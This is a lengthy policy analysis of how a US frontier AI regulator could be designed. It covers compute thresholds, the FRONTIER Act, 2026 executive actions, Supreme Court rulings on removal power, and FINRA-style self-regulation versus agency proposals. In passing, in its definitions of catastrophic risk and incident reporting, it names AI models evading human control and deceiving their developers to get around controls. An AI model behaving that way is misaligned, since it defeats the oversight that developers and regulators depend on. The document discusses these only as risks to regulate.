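# Designing a federal regulator for frontier AI: independence, placement, board, staff and security clearances

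## What would a frontier AI regulator do, and who does that work now?

A frontier AI regulator would be a public body with legal authority over the companies that build the most capable AI models. The United States has no such body, though members of Congress drafted several bills in 2026 to create one. The Trump administration, whose stated policy is to oppose any new rule-making body for AI, assembled a looser arrangement from voluntary testing, an executive order, export law and a one-page agreement with six companies.

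A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. A statute needs a more precise definition, and bills often base it on the amount of computation used in training. One example is the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, which covers the July 2026 version (she has since revised it), a frontier model is a foundation model, meaning a large model that people can adapt to many uses, whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the original run and any later substantial modification. An operation is one basic arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. Any entity in interstate or foreign commerce that has trained such a model, or has started to, counts as a frontier developer. Heavier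 duties begin at $50 million in revenue combined with $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, and the heaviest begin at $5 billion in revenue combined with $10 billion in spending.

Counting operations is attractive because a company can do it itself, before anyone tests the model. But the count measures computation, which is only a rough guide to danger. Trahan's office describes a power to raise the threshold by rule but none to lower it, which could matter if developers learn to train equally dangerous models with less computation. The alternative is to define the category by what a model can do, as the administration has, but then somebody has to test the model to find out whether the rules apply to it.

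### The tasks

Much of the regulator's work would be reading what developers write. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to write and publish a frontier AI framework, which sets out how they assess catastrophic risk, protect their models' weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and decide whether to deploy. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model materially contributes to 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, evading human control, or acting without meaningful human oversight to commit a cyberattack or what would be a serious crime if a person did it. All frontier developers, large or not, would also have to publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks, but could redact trade secrets and security details.

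Outsiders may therefore see a company's conclusions but little of its evidence. Whoever checks the company needs a legal right to the unredacted text and staff who know evaluation methods well enough to notice when a test result does not support the company's claim. The power to set what the documents must contain matters too. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) gives the example of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which complies with California's transparency law by publishing a cursory, general framework. California has no realistic way to make xAI write a better one. A federal agency with rule-making power could set minimum requirements for these frameworks.

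A regulator that tests models itself does not have to rely on the developer's results. It needs engineers who can design evaluations and elicit a model's capabilities, computing hardware, and access to the model before public release. Some staff will probably also need security clearances for tests that concern hacking or weapons, because the test material may be secret. The regulator does not need legal power to compel testing as long as developers cooperate, and federal testing before release is now formally voluntary.

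Trahan's bill would leave much of the close inspection to private assessors licensed by the government, called independent verification organisations (IVOs). Each of the very largest developers would retain an IVO, which would have access to unredacted records at any time. The IVO would judge whether the company's precautions are adequate, meaning that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is difficult to measure, and honest assessors could easily disagree about it.

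The regulator itself would then oversee the examiners by writing the licensing rules, checking the quality of assessments and revoking licences. It would need lawyers who can draft regulations and people who understand auditing, as well as the technical staff. An Illinois law has AI companies choose and pay their own auditors, and Bullock expects those auditors to compete to cause their customers the least difficulty. Illinois has no explicit power to write the conflict-of-interest and licensing rules that might prevent this.

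The government also needs staff who can read an incident report at short notice, understand it, and decide whom to warn. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have to report the theft of model weights, actual harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control over a model, or, outside a designed test, a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. A developer that failed to report could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. The reports may describe weaknesses that an attacker could use, so the office that receives them needs secure systems.

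A regulator that finds a fault may want to order the company to correct it, but the drafting has been weak on this point. Bullock examined the Great American AI Act, an earlier discussion draft that Trahan negotiated with the California Republican Jay Obernolte. Under the draft, the government could penalise a developer for failing to hire an assessor or for withholding records, but it was unclear whether the developer had to act on the assessor's findings. An agency might try to fill that gap by regulation, but Bullock doubts that the courts would allow it, because they have grown sceptical of broad readings of agency powers. He wants the statute to include an explicit enforcement power.

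The most consequential task is stopping a release. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". An IVO that found such a risk would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary would carry the burden of proof, and could then go to the federal courts in Washington. Each violation could bring a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations would be crimes. To use this power well, an agency needs technical evidence quickly and in a form that will hold up in court, so this task depends on all the others.

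### Who does the work in 2026

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, is the closest thing to a federal tester. It evaluates models before release by agreement with their developers. Anthropic and OpenAI have taken part since 2024, and many other leading laboratories joined in May 2026, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. CAISI has no power to require developers to submit models or to block a model's release.

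In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, and the White House began to look for stronger oversight. Tech Policy Press reports that some officials spoke publicly of an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves new medicines. The administration also reportedly considered mandatory reviews but dropped them, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*. President Trump postponed the signing of an executive order planned for May 21 because he thought the text might "get in the way of" America's lead over China.

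On June 2, the president signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up a review process. Under that process, the agencies run a classified benchmark of a model's cyber capabilities, and the NSA's director decides whether the model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The developer of a covered model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get access, which in turn comes before any public release. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

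The order's benchmark measures only hacking ability, so a model that was dangerous in biology but mediocre at hacking would fall outside it. The Commerce Department, which houses the government's existing testers, has only a consulting role. The order also rules out reading it as authority for any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners, against Anthropic. Bullock describes the decision as a ban on foreign nationals using Fable 5, the public model in the Mythos class. A reported vulnerability had prompted the decision, and people disagreed about how serious it was. In practice Anthropic had to withdraw the model from everyone, presumably because a public service can't easily establish each user's nationality. Anthropic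 could offer its models again from July 1.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to the public on June 26 but instead gave it to a small group of partners that day. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes the partners as vetted by the federal government. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, quotes OpenAI's explanation ("At their request, we are starting with a limited preview") and a blunter post from the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, which began "Bad news". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

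### A licensing system without a statute?

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that these steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does. The government now decides what standard a model must meet, who may have it early and when the public may have it. The think tank considers OpenAI's consent voluntary in name only, since the company had just watched what happened to Anthropic. That is an inference about motive, and OpenAI's statement mentions only a request. Still, the company gave up its planned launch and waited until the government was satisfied, much as a licence applicant would.

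The arrangement lacks the part of licensing that protects the applicant, because a company that fails the review cannot look up the criteria. The agencies reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. In September the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued to enforce its request for information about the framework (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). It was still unpublished in mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) could not establish which models it covers. The Center for American Progress worries that an administration could abuse this secrecy, for example by naming one political party's committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the other's, or by holding back a model while a competitor's goes ahead. These cases are hypothetical, and the think tank concedes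 that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but it points out that the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February.

Others object to the improvisation more than the motive. Bullock thinks the restriction on Fable 5 may have been justified, but officials were caught by surprise and used legal powers that Congress never designed for AI, with no due process for the company. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, complained to Politico of "no hiring of experts" and an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", as PYMNTS reported. According to an analysis in Just Security, the president could not lawfully impose a permit system without authority from a new or existing statute. That may explain why the administration turned to export law, though Bullock calls the authority potentially questionable.

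The administration's first argument against a new rule-making body is that regulation would slow the industry. In the executive order, Trump credits American leadership in AI to the industry's talent and to a refusal to burden it with regulation. Earlier in the year, the White House's policy framework had told Congress to "not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI" (quoted by Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*). The White House preferred to rely on existing sector regulators and industry-led standards. The James Madison Institute argues that a regulatory choke point, however well intended, would become a tool of whichever administration inherited it, and that companies could instead share new models with CAISI a few weeks early under existing law.

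The Center for American Progress has nearly the same fear about the present system. Both expect presidents to abuse control over releases, but they disagree about whether a statute would create that control or limit it. After June, the second view looks stronger, because the government exercised that control without any AI statute.

[Correction: the last sentence above contains a garbled phrase. It should read: "After June the second view looks stronger: the government exercised the control without any AI statute, so declining to write one has not kept it out of a president's hands."]

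### The September accord

The administration's next step was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is its new name for AI). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (which later government statements list under SpaceX) signed it on September 29. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", and the text allows for later "laws or regulations". Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

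The Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, oversees the accord. It adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), and on December 3 it agreed on dates with the six companies. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance. The pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The companies also choose their own auditors, and no licensing regime covers those auditors, a situation Bullock warned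 about in Illinois.

### Three forms for a regulator

If Congress writes a statute, it could give the work to an office inside an existing department, under a secretary who answers to the president. The FRONTIER Act does this by creating an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Congress could instead create a commission outside the departments, where several members share the decisions, as at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Or it could rely on a private body that the industry funds and a government agency supervises, as the SEC supervises the organisation that polices American stockbrokers. Engineers could test models under any of these arrangements, but the credibility of an order to halt a company's work depends on who can overrule or dismiss the person who signs it.

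## How independent of the president can a federal regulator be?

The president can dismiss the head of almost any federal regulator for any reason. The Supreme Court settled this on June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*. For about ninety years before that, Congress could protect the leaders of certain agencies from dismissal unless they misbehaved. Congress still has other ways to make a regulator more independent of the president, but it designed most of them to work alongside that protection, and some do little without it.

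### The devices

Removal protection is a rule that the president may dismiss an official only for stated causes. The usual wording comes from the law on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices consumer fraud and unfair competition. It allows dismissal for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", but not for disagreeing with the president.

When members serve fixed terms that end in different years, a new president inherits most of them and replaces them slowly. FTC commissioners serve for seven years and governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, for fourteen. Without removal protection, however, the president can fire members before their terms end.

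A multi-member commission decides by vote, so a president who wants a particular result has to persuade or replace a majority of its members. Congress often requires party balance as well. The FTC typically has three members from the president's party and two from the other, according to the BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*. The minority members can't outvote the majority, but they see the same files and can object in public.

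Funding is another means of controlling a regulator. Most agencies depend on annual appropriations from Congress, which the president's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) releases in portions. The Federal Reserve has its own income. Some designs for an AI regulator would similarly rely on industry fees, including the one in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026). Fees mainly make a regulator independent of Congress rather than of the president.

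An agency may also have its own power to sue. Many federal agencies depend on the Justice Department to bring their cases, and the president can fire the attorney general, who decides whether to bring them. The FTC can sue on its own, and in September 2025 it obtained a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon.

The last device is freedom from White House review of rules. Under a 1993 executive order, ordinary departments must send significant regulations to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a part of OMB, before publishing them. Independent agencies were exempt until 2025, according to the National Law Review. The exemption came from the order's own definitions, so a president could end it with a new executive order.

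### From *Humphrey's Executor* to the emergency orders

The Constitution gives "the executive Power" to the president and has no general rule on dismissing officials. The Supreme Court first took a broad view of the president's power to remove them in *Myers v. United States* (1926). President Wilson had fired the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without the Senate consent that a statute required. The Court held the requirement invalid, reasoning that a president can't execute the laws alone and must be able to remove the people who execute them for him.

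Nine years later the Supreme Court made an exception. President Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner, because he wanted someone friendlier to the New Deal. After Humphrey died, his executor pursued the claim for his back pay, and in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) the justices ruled for the estate. They described the FTC's work as "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial", meaning that it made rules and decided disputes on behalf of Congress and the courts and exercised no executive power. Congress could therefore limit the president's power to fire commissioners, and it went on to create one independent agency after another.

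The description was never a good fit for a body that investigates and prosecutes companies. In 1988, in *Morrison v. Olson*, the Court itself conceded that the FTC's powers would count as executive "at least to some degree". It then began to confine the exception:

- *Free Enterprise Fund* (2010) concerned the board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. The SEC could remove the board's members only for cause, and the Court took it that the president could remove SEC commissioners only for cause. The justices struck down this double layer of protection but left the board in existence, with members whom the SEC could dismiss at will.
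- *Seila Law* (2020) ended removal protection for the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.
- *Collins v. Yellen* (2021) did the same for the head of the Federal Housing Finance Agency. As Ballotpedia points out, neither *Seila Law* nor *Collins* overturned *Humphrey's Executor*.

Even in 2021, Congress could not have protected a single AI administrator from being fired at will by the president. It could still have created a commission whose members could be removed only for cause. President Trump tested that protection in his second term by dismissing dozens of members of such bodies. Lower courts reinstated some of them, citing *Humphrey's Executor*, and the government asked the Supreme Court for emergency orders, which determine who holds an office while a case continues.

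In May 2025 the Court sided with the president over the dismissals of Gwynne Wilcox of the National Labor Relations Board and Cathy Harris of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals. The majority thought the government was likely to show that both boards exercise considerable executive power, and that letting a dismissed official keep using that power would do more harm than wrongly keeping one out. Justice Elena Kagan wrote in dissent that Congress had meant the members to serve full terms, "protected from a President's desire to substitute his political allies", as quoted in Fortune. In September the Court issued a similar order against Rebecca Slaughter, a commissioner at the agency involved in *Humphrey's Executor*, and agreed to reconsider that 1935 decision.

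### What *Slaughter* decided

Trump had told Slaughter and her fellow Democrat Alvaro Bedoya that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, but he named no cause under the statute. The justices held, by six votes to three, that the FTC's removal protection violates the separation of powers. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that officials "must be removable by the President at will" if they are within his "general administrative control". He added that if anything was left of *Humphrey's Executor*, the Court overruled it.

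Roberts relied on the FTC's powers to issue rules with the force of law, decide cases against companies in its own proceedings, and sue in federal court for the United States. The Court treated all three as executive. An AI regulator that set minimum standards for safety frameworks, fined developers and halted releases would use much the same powers. If Congress gave those powers to an independent commission, the president could almost certainly remove its members at will, even if the statute said otherwise.

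The rest of the statute would probably survive. In earlier cases the Court cut out the invalid protection and left the agency's powers alone, and in *Slaughter* it defended that practice without ruling on it. Legislators who voted for a strong regulator because it was independent could end up with a strong regulator under direct presidential control. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, asked whether Congress would have delegated so much power to the older agencies had it known that presidents would come to control them. He doubted that Congress could easily take the power back, since a president would probably veto the attempt. With a new regulator, Congress can consider the question before it delegates power.

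### What *Slaughter* left open

The Federal Reserve is the one clear exception. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), five justices refused to let Trump remove Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whom he accused of mortgage fraud, while she challenged her dismissal. They upheld the Federal Reserve Act's protection against removal and ruled that a governor must have notice of the charges and a chance to answer them. They didn't decide whether the allegations were true or would justify removal.

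Roberts, who wrote both opinions, based the exception on history. The First Congress chartered a national bank in 1791 whose directors answered only to private stockholders, and a second bank followed in 1816. He reasoned that the Federal Reserve continues that tradition of keeping monetary policy away from politics. Justice Amy Coney Barrett saw "serious tension" between the two rulings. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that the Court may look for founding-era precedents when other agencies claim an exception. An AI regulator would probably struggle to find one.

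A body without enforcement powers has a better chance of independence from the president. The *Slaughter* opinion contrasts the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may merely assist Congress in making laws. Congress could perhaps protect the leaders of an office from removal if the office tested models and reported the results to Congress but issued no rules or orders. The Court has not ruled on such a body. Unless developers cooperated, the office would need another agency to get it access to their models.

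The Court also left open whether its reasoning applies to specialised courts outside the ordinary judiciary, such as the Tax Court. A court of this type could hear developers' appeals. But the three dissenting justices asked why such judges would be exempt when the majority treats an agency's decisions in disputes as executive acts, and nobody has a firm answer yet.

The officials below a regulator's leaders include "inferior officers," who have limited authority and work under a presidential appointee. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the justices did not say whether the president can dismiss such an officer directly, or whether Congress can still restrict the dismissal. According to the report, the ruling may also affect ordinary civil servants. These questions may matter a good deal for an AI regulator,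 because a director of testing who is sure of keeping the job is freer to report an unwelcome result.

### White House control without dismissals

More than a year before *Slaughter*, Trump weakened several of the other devices. Executive Order 14215, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies*, which he signed on February 18, 2025, made independent agencies submit their significant regulations to OIRA before publication. It exempted the Federal Reserve's monetary policy but not its supervision of banks.

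The order covers much more than rules. OMB's director sets performance standards for the heads of independent agencies and reports to the president on how well they meet them. To advance the president's priorities, the director may also adjust the portions in which an agency receives its money and, where the law allows, bar spending on particular activities. Agency chairs must consult regularly with White House policy staff, clear their strategic plans with OMB and create a post for a White House liaison.

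The order's rule on legal interpretation could affect an AI regulator most. Under it, the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general bind every employee of the executive branch, and no employee may contradict them in a regulation or in court without permission. Suppose a statute let the regulator act against "catastrophic risk" and the attorney general read the phrase to cover only attacks with biological weapons. The regulator's lawyers could not argue for a wider reading without permission, even if Congress had authorized them to bring their own cases.

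A later president could revoke the order. Congress could try to exempt a new regulator from White House review, but the president could still dismiss the regulator's head for refusing to send him a draft.

### The dismissal of a nuclear safety regulator

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is probably the existing agency most similar to a frontier AI regulator. It licenses a technology whose failures are rare but potentially very large, it depends on scarce technical staff, and it had five members with fixed terms. On June 13, 2025, one of those members, Christopher Hanson, received an e-mail saying that his position was "terminated effective immediately".

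Trump had himself appointed Hanson in 2020, as NOTUS reported, and President Biden later made him chair. The Senate had confirmed him for another term running to 2029. He was the first commissioner any president had fired since the NRC's creation in 1975, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*.

The White House alleged no technical error when it fired a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A spokeswoman said that "all organizations are more effective when leaders are rowing in the same direction" (Michigan Public, *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 2025). Three weeks earlier, Trump had signed Executive Order 14300, in which he faulted the commission for approving too few reactors and set deadlines for its licensing decisions. *White House fires NRC commissioner* (Behr, 2025) reported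 speculation that the White House wanted a much stronger role in regulating the safety of new reactors, which Trump calls a key to powering AI.

Democrats objected that Congress had made the commission independent to protect public safety. The American Nuclear Society (2025), a professional body devoted to the peaceful uses of nuclear technology, also objected, saying that arbitrary removals create "regulatory uncertainty" and could delay new reactors. Investors value a licence less if the next president can replace the commissioners who granted it.

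The commission was revising 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents because of the order, according to a letter to its chairman, Ho Nieh, that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published in September 2026. One proposal would drop the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" and rely on fixed thresholds. In November the commission limited reviews by its independent committee of reactor experts to novel and safety-significant issues, in part to meet the order's deadlines, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The expert committee's chairman supported the change. Nieh defends the agency's autonomy by saying that "independence does not mean isolation", and argues that the growing demand for power requires faster licensing, as reported by Acharya (2026) in *'Independence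 does not mean isolation'*.

The remaining commissioners made these judgements after seeing Hanson lose his job over direction rather than performance, and an outsider can't easily tell how much that influenced them. We can't say that his dismissal caused all these changes, because the order came first and the commission might have carried it out even if he had stayed. The changes also don't prove that reactors have become less safe, since some of the old rules may have cost more than they were worth.

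### Should the president control it?

Supporters of independence argue that delaying a model hurts a company and the economy now, while the accident that the delay prevents might have come years later, under another president, or never. An official who answers to someone facing an election may therefore give the future too little weight. Alexander Hamilton made this argument about the national bank. He wanted its managers to be able to resist "the temptations of momentary exigencies".

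Hamilton also feared that mere suspicion of political manipulation would ruin the bank's credit, and Roberts quotes him with approval in *Cook*. The same concern applies well to AI. Even a justified restriction on Anthropic's models was bound to look like punishment to some people because of the company's legal fight with the Defense Department, and a regulator that the president could not dismiss would have been easier to believe.

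The majority in *Slaughter* replies that such agencies are still subject to politics, because members of Congress gain the influence that the president loses. Roberts cites a 2001 article by Kagan, now one of the dissenters, in support. Gorsuch adds that Humphrey himself seems to have got his post through party loyalty and had close ties to lumber interests that the FTC had investigated. This is a good reply to anyone who expects a commission of neutral experts, but a weaker one to the worry about favouritism. Five people who owe their jobs to different politicians are harder to turn against one company than a single official who owes the job to one politician.

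The first argument for presidential control is that if the president controls the regulator, voters know whom to blame when it fails. In the Court's words, "the diffusion of power carries with it a diffusion of accountability." But voters can only judge what they can see, and in 2026 the administration did not publish its criteria for reviewing new models. Few people, moreover, choose a president based on how one model release was handled. *A President Unbound*, a critique in the *California Law Review*, predicts that the ruling will give the president more unchecked power.

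National security is a stronger argument for presidential control. The president directs the intelligence agencies, controls most access to secrets and may know of a threat that a commission does not. A regulator that cleared a model over the National Security Agency's objections could do real damage. But the president would keep his own powers, such as export controls, under any design. Making the regulator independent would limit only his control over its orders. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an independent commission, set security requirements for nuclear plants for fifty years before a president fired one of its members.

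The need for speed is also an argument for presidential control, since commissions have to assemble, deliberate and vote, and stolen model weights can spread in hours. Congress could avoid most of this delay by letting a chair issue a short-term emergency order that the full commission must then confirm. But presidents also want speed outside emergencies. The White House wanted faster approvals at the NRC, whose independence was meant to guard against that kind of haste.

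The arguments seem to favor independence for decisions about individual companies and presidential control in emergencies. Congress can no longer separate these roles by protecting only some officials from removal, so it has to use other means.

### What Congress can still rely on

The Congressional Research Service describes several ways Congress can limit the president's control of a regulator. The Senate can refuse to confirm a nominee, which gives it some influence over whom the president chooses. Congress can require a quorum, so that a commission can't act with too few members. It can require a supermajority, which on a commission balanced between the parties means that at least one member of the minority has to agree. It can also prescribe procedures, such as public comment, evidence and hearings, and the Supreme Court has never questioned such general rules. Congress can also withhold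 power by delegating less or by dividing the work between agencies.

Procedure looks the most dependable of these, because it applies to whoever holds the office and is enforced by judges, whom the president can't dismiss. The July version of the FRONTIER Act already includes some procedural requirements, such as time limits and hearings for orders to suspend a model. Even if the president dismissed the official who signs such an order, a judge could still review it.

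Quorums and supermajorities are riskier. If a rule requires four votes out of five seats and the president dismisses both minority members, the commission can't act until the Senate confirms someone new. That would hinder a president who wanted to punish a company, but it would help one who wanted no enforcement. Requiring party balance alone is even weaker, since the president can dismiss the minority members and leave their seats empty. Staggered terms and separate funding remain lawful, but a president who can dismiss members doesn't have to wait for their terms to end or cut the commission's budget.

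Almost all of these devices can stop a regulator from doing what the president wants, or delay it, but they can't make it act against his wishes, which was the purpose of removal protection. The nearest substitute is to give the regulator less discretion. A statute can require it to test every covered model by a deadline, send the results to Congress and publish its reasons for allowing a release. Courts can sometimes order an agency to perform a duty that a statute spells out. Congress could also give the testing to a separate body that only investigates and reports, and protect its leaders from removal in the hope that the Court will stand by what it wrote about such bodies. The president could still decline to act on a bad result, but it would be harder for him to keep it secret.

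## Should it be a government agency or an industry-funded body under government supervision?

A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is a private body, funded by an industry, that makes and enforces rules for its members under a government agency's supervision. One example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers. The president can dismiss members of the SEC but not FINRA's directors, and since *Slaughter* this difference has become one of the main reasons for copying FINRA. In the summer of 2026 Google, the head of its AI laboratory and, reportedly, the Treasury secretary proposed something similar for AI. OpenAI and Anthropic proposed relying on a government body instead.

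### How FINRA works

Stock exchanges policed their own members long before the federal government did, and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 mostly let them continue. The new SEC held its powers in reserve. William O. Douglas, one of its first chairmen, compared them to a shotgun "behind the door", loaded but ideally never used. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, quotes the remark in its analysis of the FINRA model. Congress soon extended self-regulation under SEC supervision to brokers who traded outside the exchanges, and their association later became FINRA.

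A brokerage firm has to join FINRA to do business with the public, whereas a company can choose which stock exchange to list its shares on, and so which exchange's rules to follow. Congress did not generally require brokers to join an SRO until 1983, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), an opinion piece by the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, and their fees give it a budget of $1.3 billion, almost as large as the SEC's.

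FINRA drafts its own rules on matters such as fraud, record-keeping and the supervision of employees, and files them with the SEC. A major change goes out for public comment and needs the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months, as Thomas explains. A minor change takes effect on publication, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules on its own initiative, though it seldom does. The rules bind every member, including those that opposed them.

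FINRA's staff inspect firms and investigate suspected violations. If a case goes against a broker, FINRA can fine or suspend the broker, order them to repay customers, or bar them from the industry for good. The broker can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court.

In 1975, after the exchanges had left gaps in their own policing, Congress made more of their rules and disciplinary decisions subject to federal approval or review, and gave the SEC more power to enforce the law itself. The Cato Institute describes a gradual "federalization", in which the private body keeps most of the daily work while the agency increasingly decides what it may do. Because the SEC's role has grown over time, anyone who wants to copy FINRA has to decide how much control to give the agency.

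### The proposals to copy it

In April 2026, Mark Thomas, then a law student at Harvard, argued for an industry self-regulatory organisation (SRO) under government supervision. He argued that a developer that tests its models for longer loses customers to one that doesn't, and that antitrust law makes it risky for the two to agree to take more time. A statute could put every developer under the same rules and exempt the rule-making from antitrust law. Under his plan, Congress would create a supervising agency, which would recognise the Frontier Model Forum, an association of most of the leading developers, as the SRO. If a model scored above some limit on a test of dangerous biological knowledge, for example, its developer would have to complete further tests. If the developer released the model without completing them, the SRO could suspend it and impose a fine.

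Thomas's July article, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026), gave the government a larger role. The supervisor would decide which companies had to join, because existing members would want to draw the line to suit themselves. It could demand a rule on a given subject by a deadline and write its own if the SRO's answer was inadequate. It could also sue members itself. Thomas now wanted to build the supervisor from the part of CAISI that tests models and keep it in the Commerce Department. Foreign developers would have to obey the rules but could not vote on them. He suggested that the president could start a voluntary version before any statute passed, by using the Defense Production Act to shield the companies' cooperation from antitrust claims.

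Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), published in June between his two articles, cites the first and calls the body a frontier AI regulatory organisation, or FARO. It keeps membership for every developer of a frontier model, industry funding and a government veto, but leaves open which department would hold the veto. The checks would be much lighter than FINRA's, since a broker can't decline a FINRA inspection or choose which papers the inspector reads. At first, outside auditors would visit once a year to see whether a company had followed its own safety framework. Google's announcement, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Kent Walker, 2026), calls these audits "voluntary". The auditors would work from "predefined, standardized, and focused sets of documents", the company could correct problems before they finished the report, and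 only the FARO would receive it. Tests against common standards would come later, once those standards exist.

*A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, a July 14 essay by Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis, proposes a standards body centred on testing. Industry would provide most of its money, and its board would include independent experts. Developers would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body would also set the benchmarks that decide which models count as frontier models, a power that Thomas gives to the government. Hassabis says it could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough, which goes well beyond anything FINRA does for stockbrokers. The essay does not cover fines,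 investigations or appeals. The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised the plan.

Three days later Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would resemble FINRA and report to the SEC. According to the version in Claims Journal, the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing the plan and the president had not yet seen it. Officials hoped it would satisfy AI companies that disliked the improvised restrictions of June and banks worried about hacking. Bloomberg's sources could not say who would pay for the regulator, what it would test or how much control the SEC would have. In early September Hoefer still wrote that the administration was "reportedly considering" such a body. At the end of that month the White House announced its voluntary accord instead. Neither the accord nor the deadlines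 that followed in December create an SRO.

### The proposals that rely on a government body

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes making CAISI permanent by statute and giving it money, faster hiring and access to classified computers. Once CAISI had the capacity, developers would have to submit the most capable models to it for evaluation before release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed its deadline, even because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

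This plan avoids most of the legal trouble an SRO faces, because the evaluator has little power over the companies. Its weakness is the deadline, because a company would lose nothing if CAISI were short of staff, and Congress or a president could make the evaluation meaningless by underfunding the office. Publication would still put some pressure on a developer that ignored a bad result, but only if the public version showed how bad the result was.

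Anthropic wanted an agency that could act on what it learned. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft and named the Federal Aviation Administration as the agency to imitate. He wrote that the government should be able to block or reverse a release, but only over four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. Anthropic (2026) set out the details in a framework published alongside the essay. Outside evaluators would examine each developer's models and publish their views. An agency could act if a company skipped the required reports, if its evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest or lacked sufficient access, or if the developer's or evaluator's assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. It could fine the company, bar further releases until the company corrected the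 fault and, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

The framework offers lawmakers several ways to limit that agency. They could require it to go to court for each remedy instead of issuing orders itself, and could bar it from acting on its own estimate of the risk. An aviation regulator has neither limit, since it can ground an aircraft on its own judgement.

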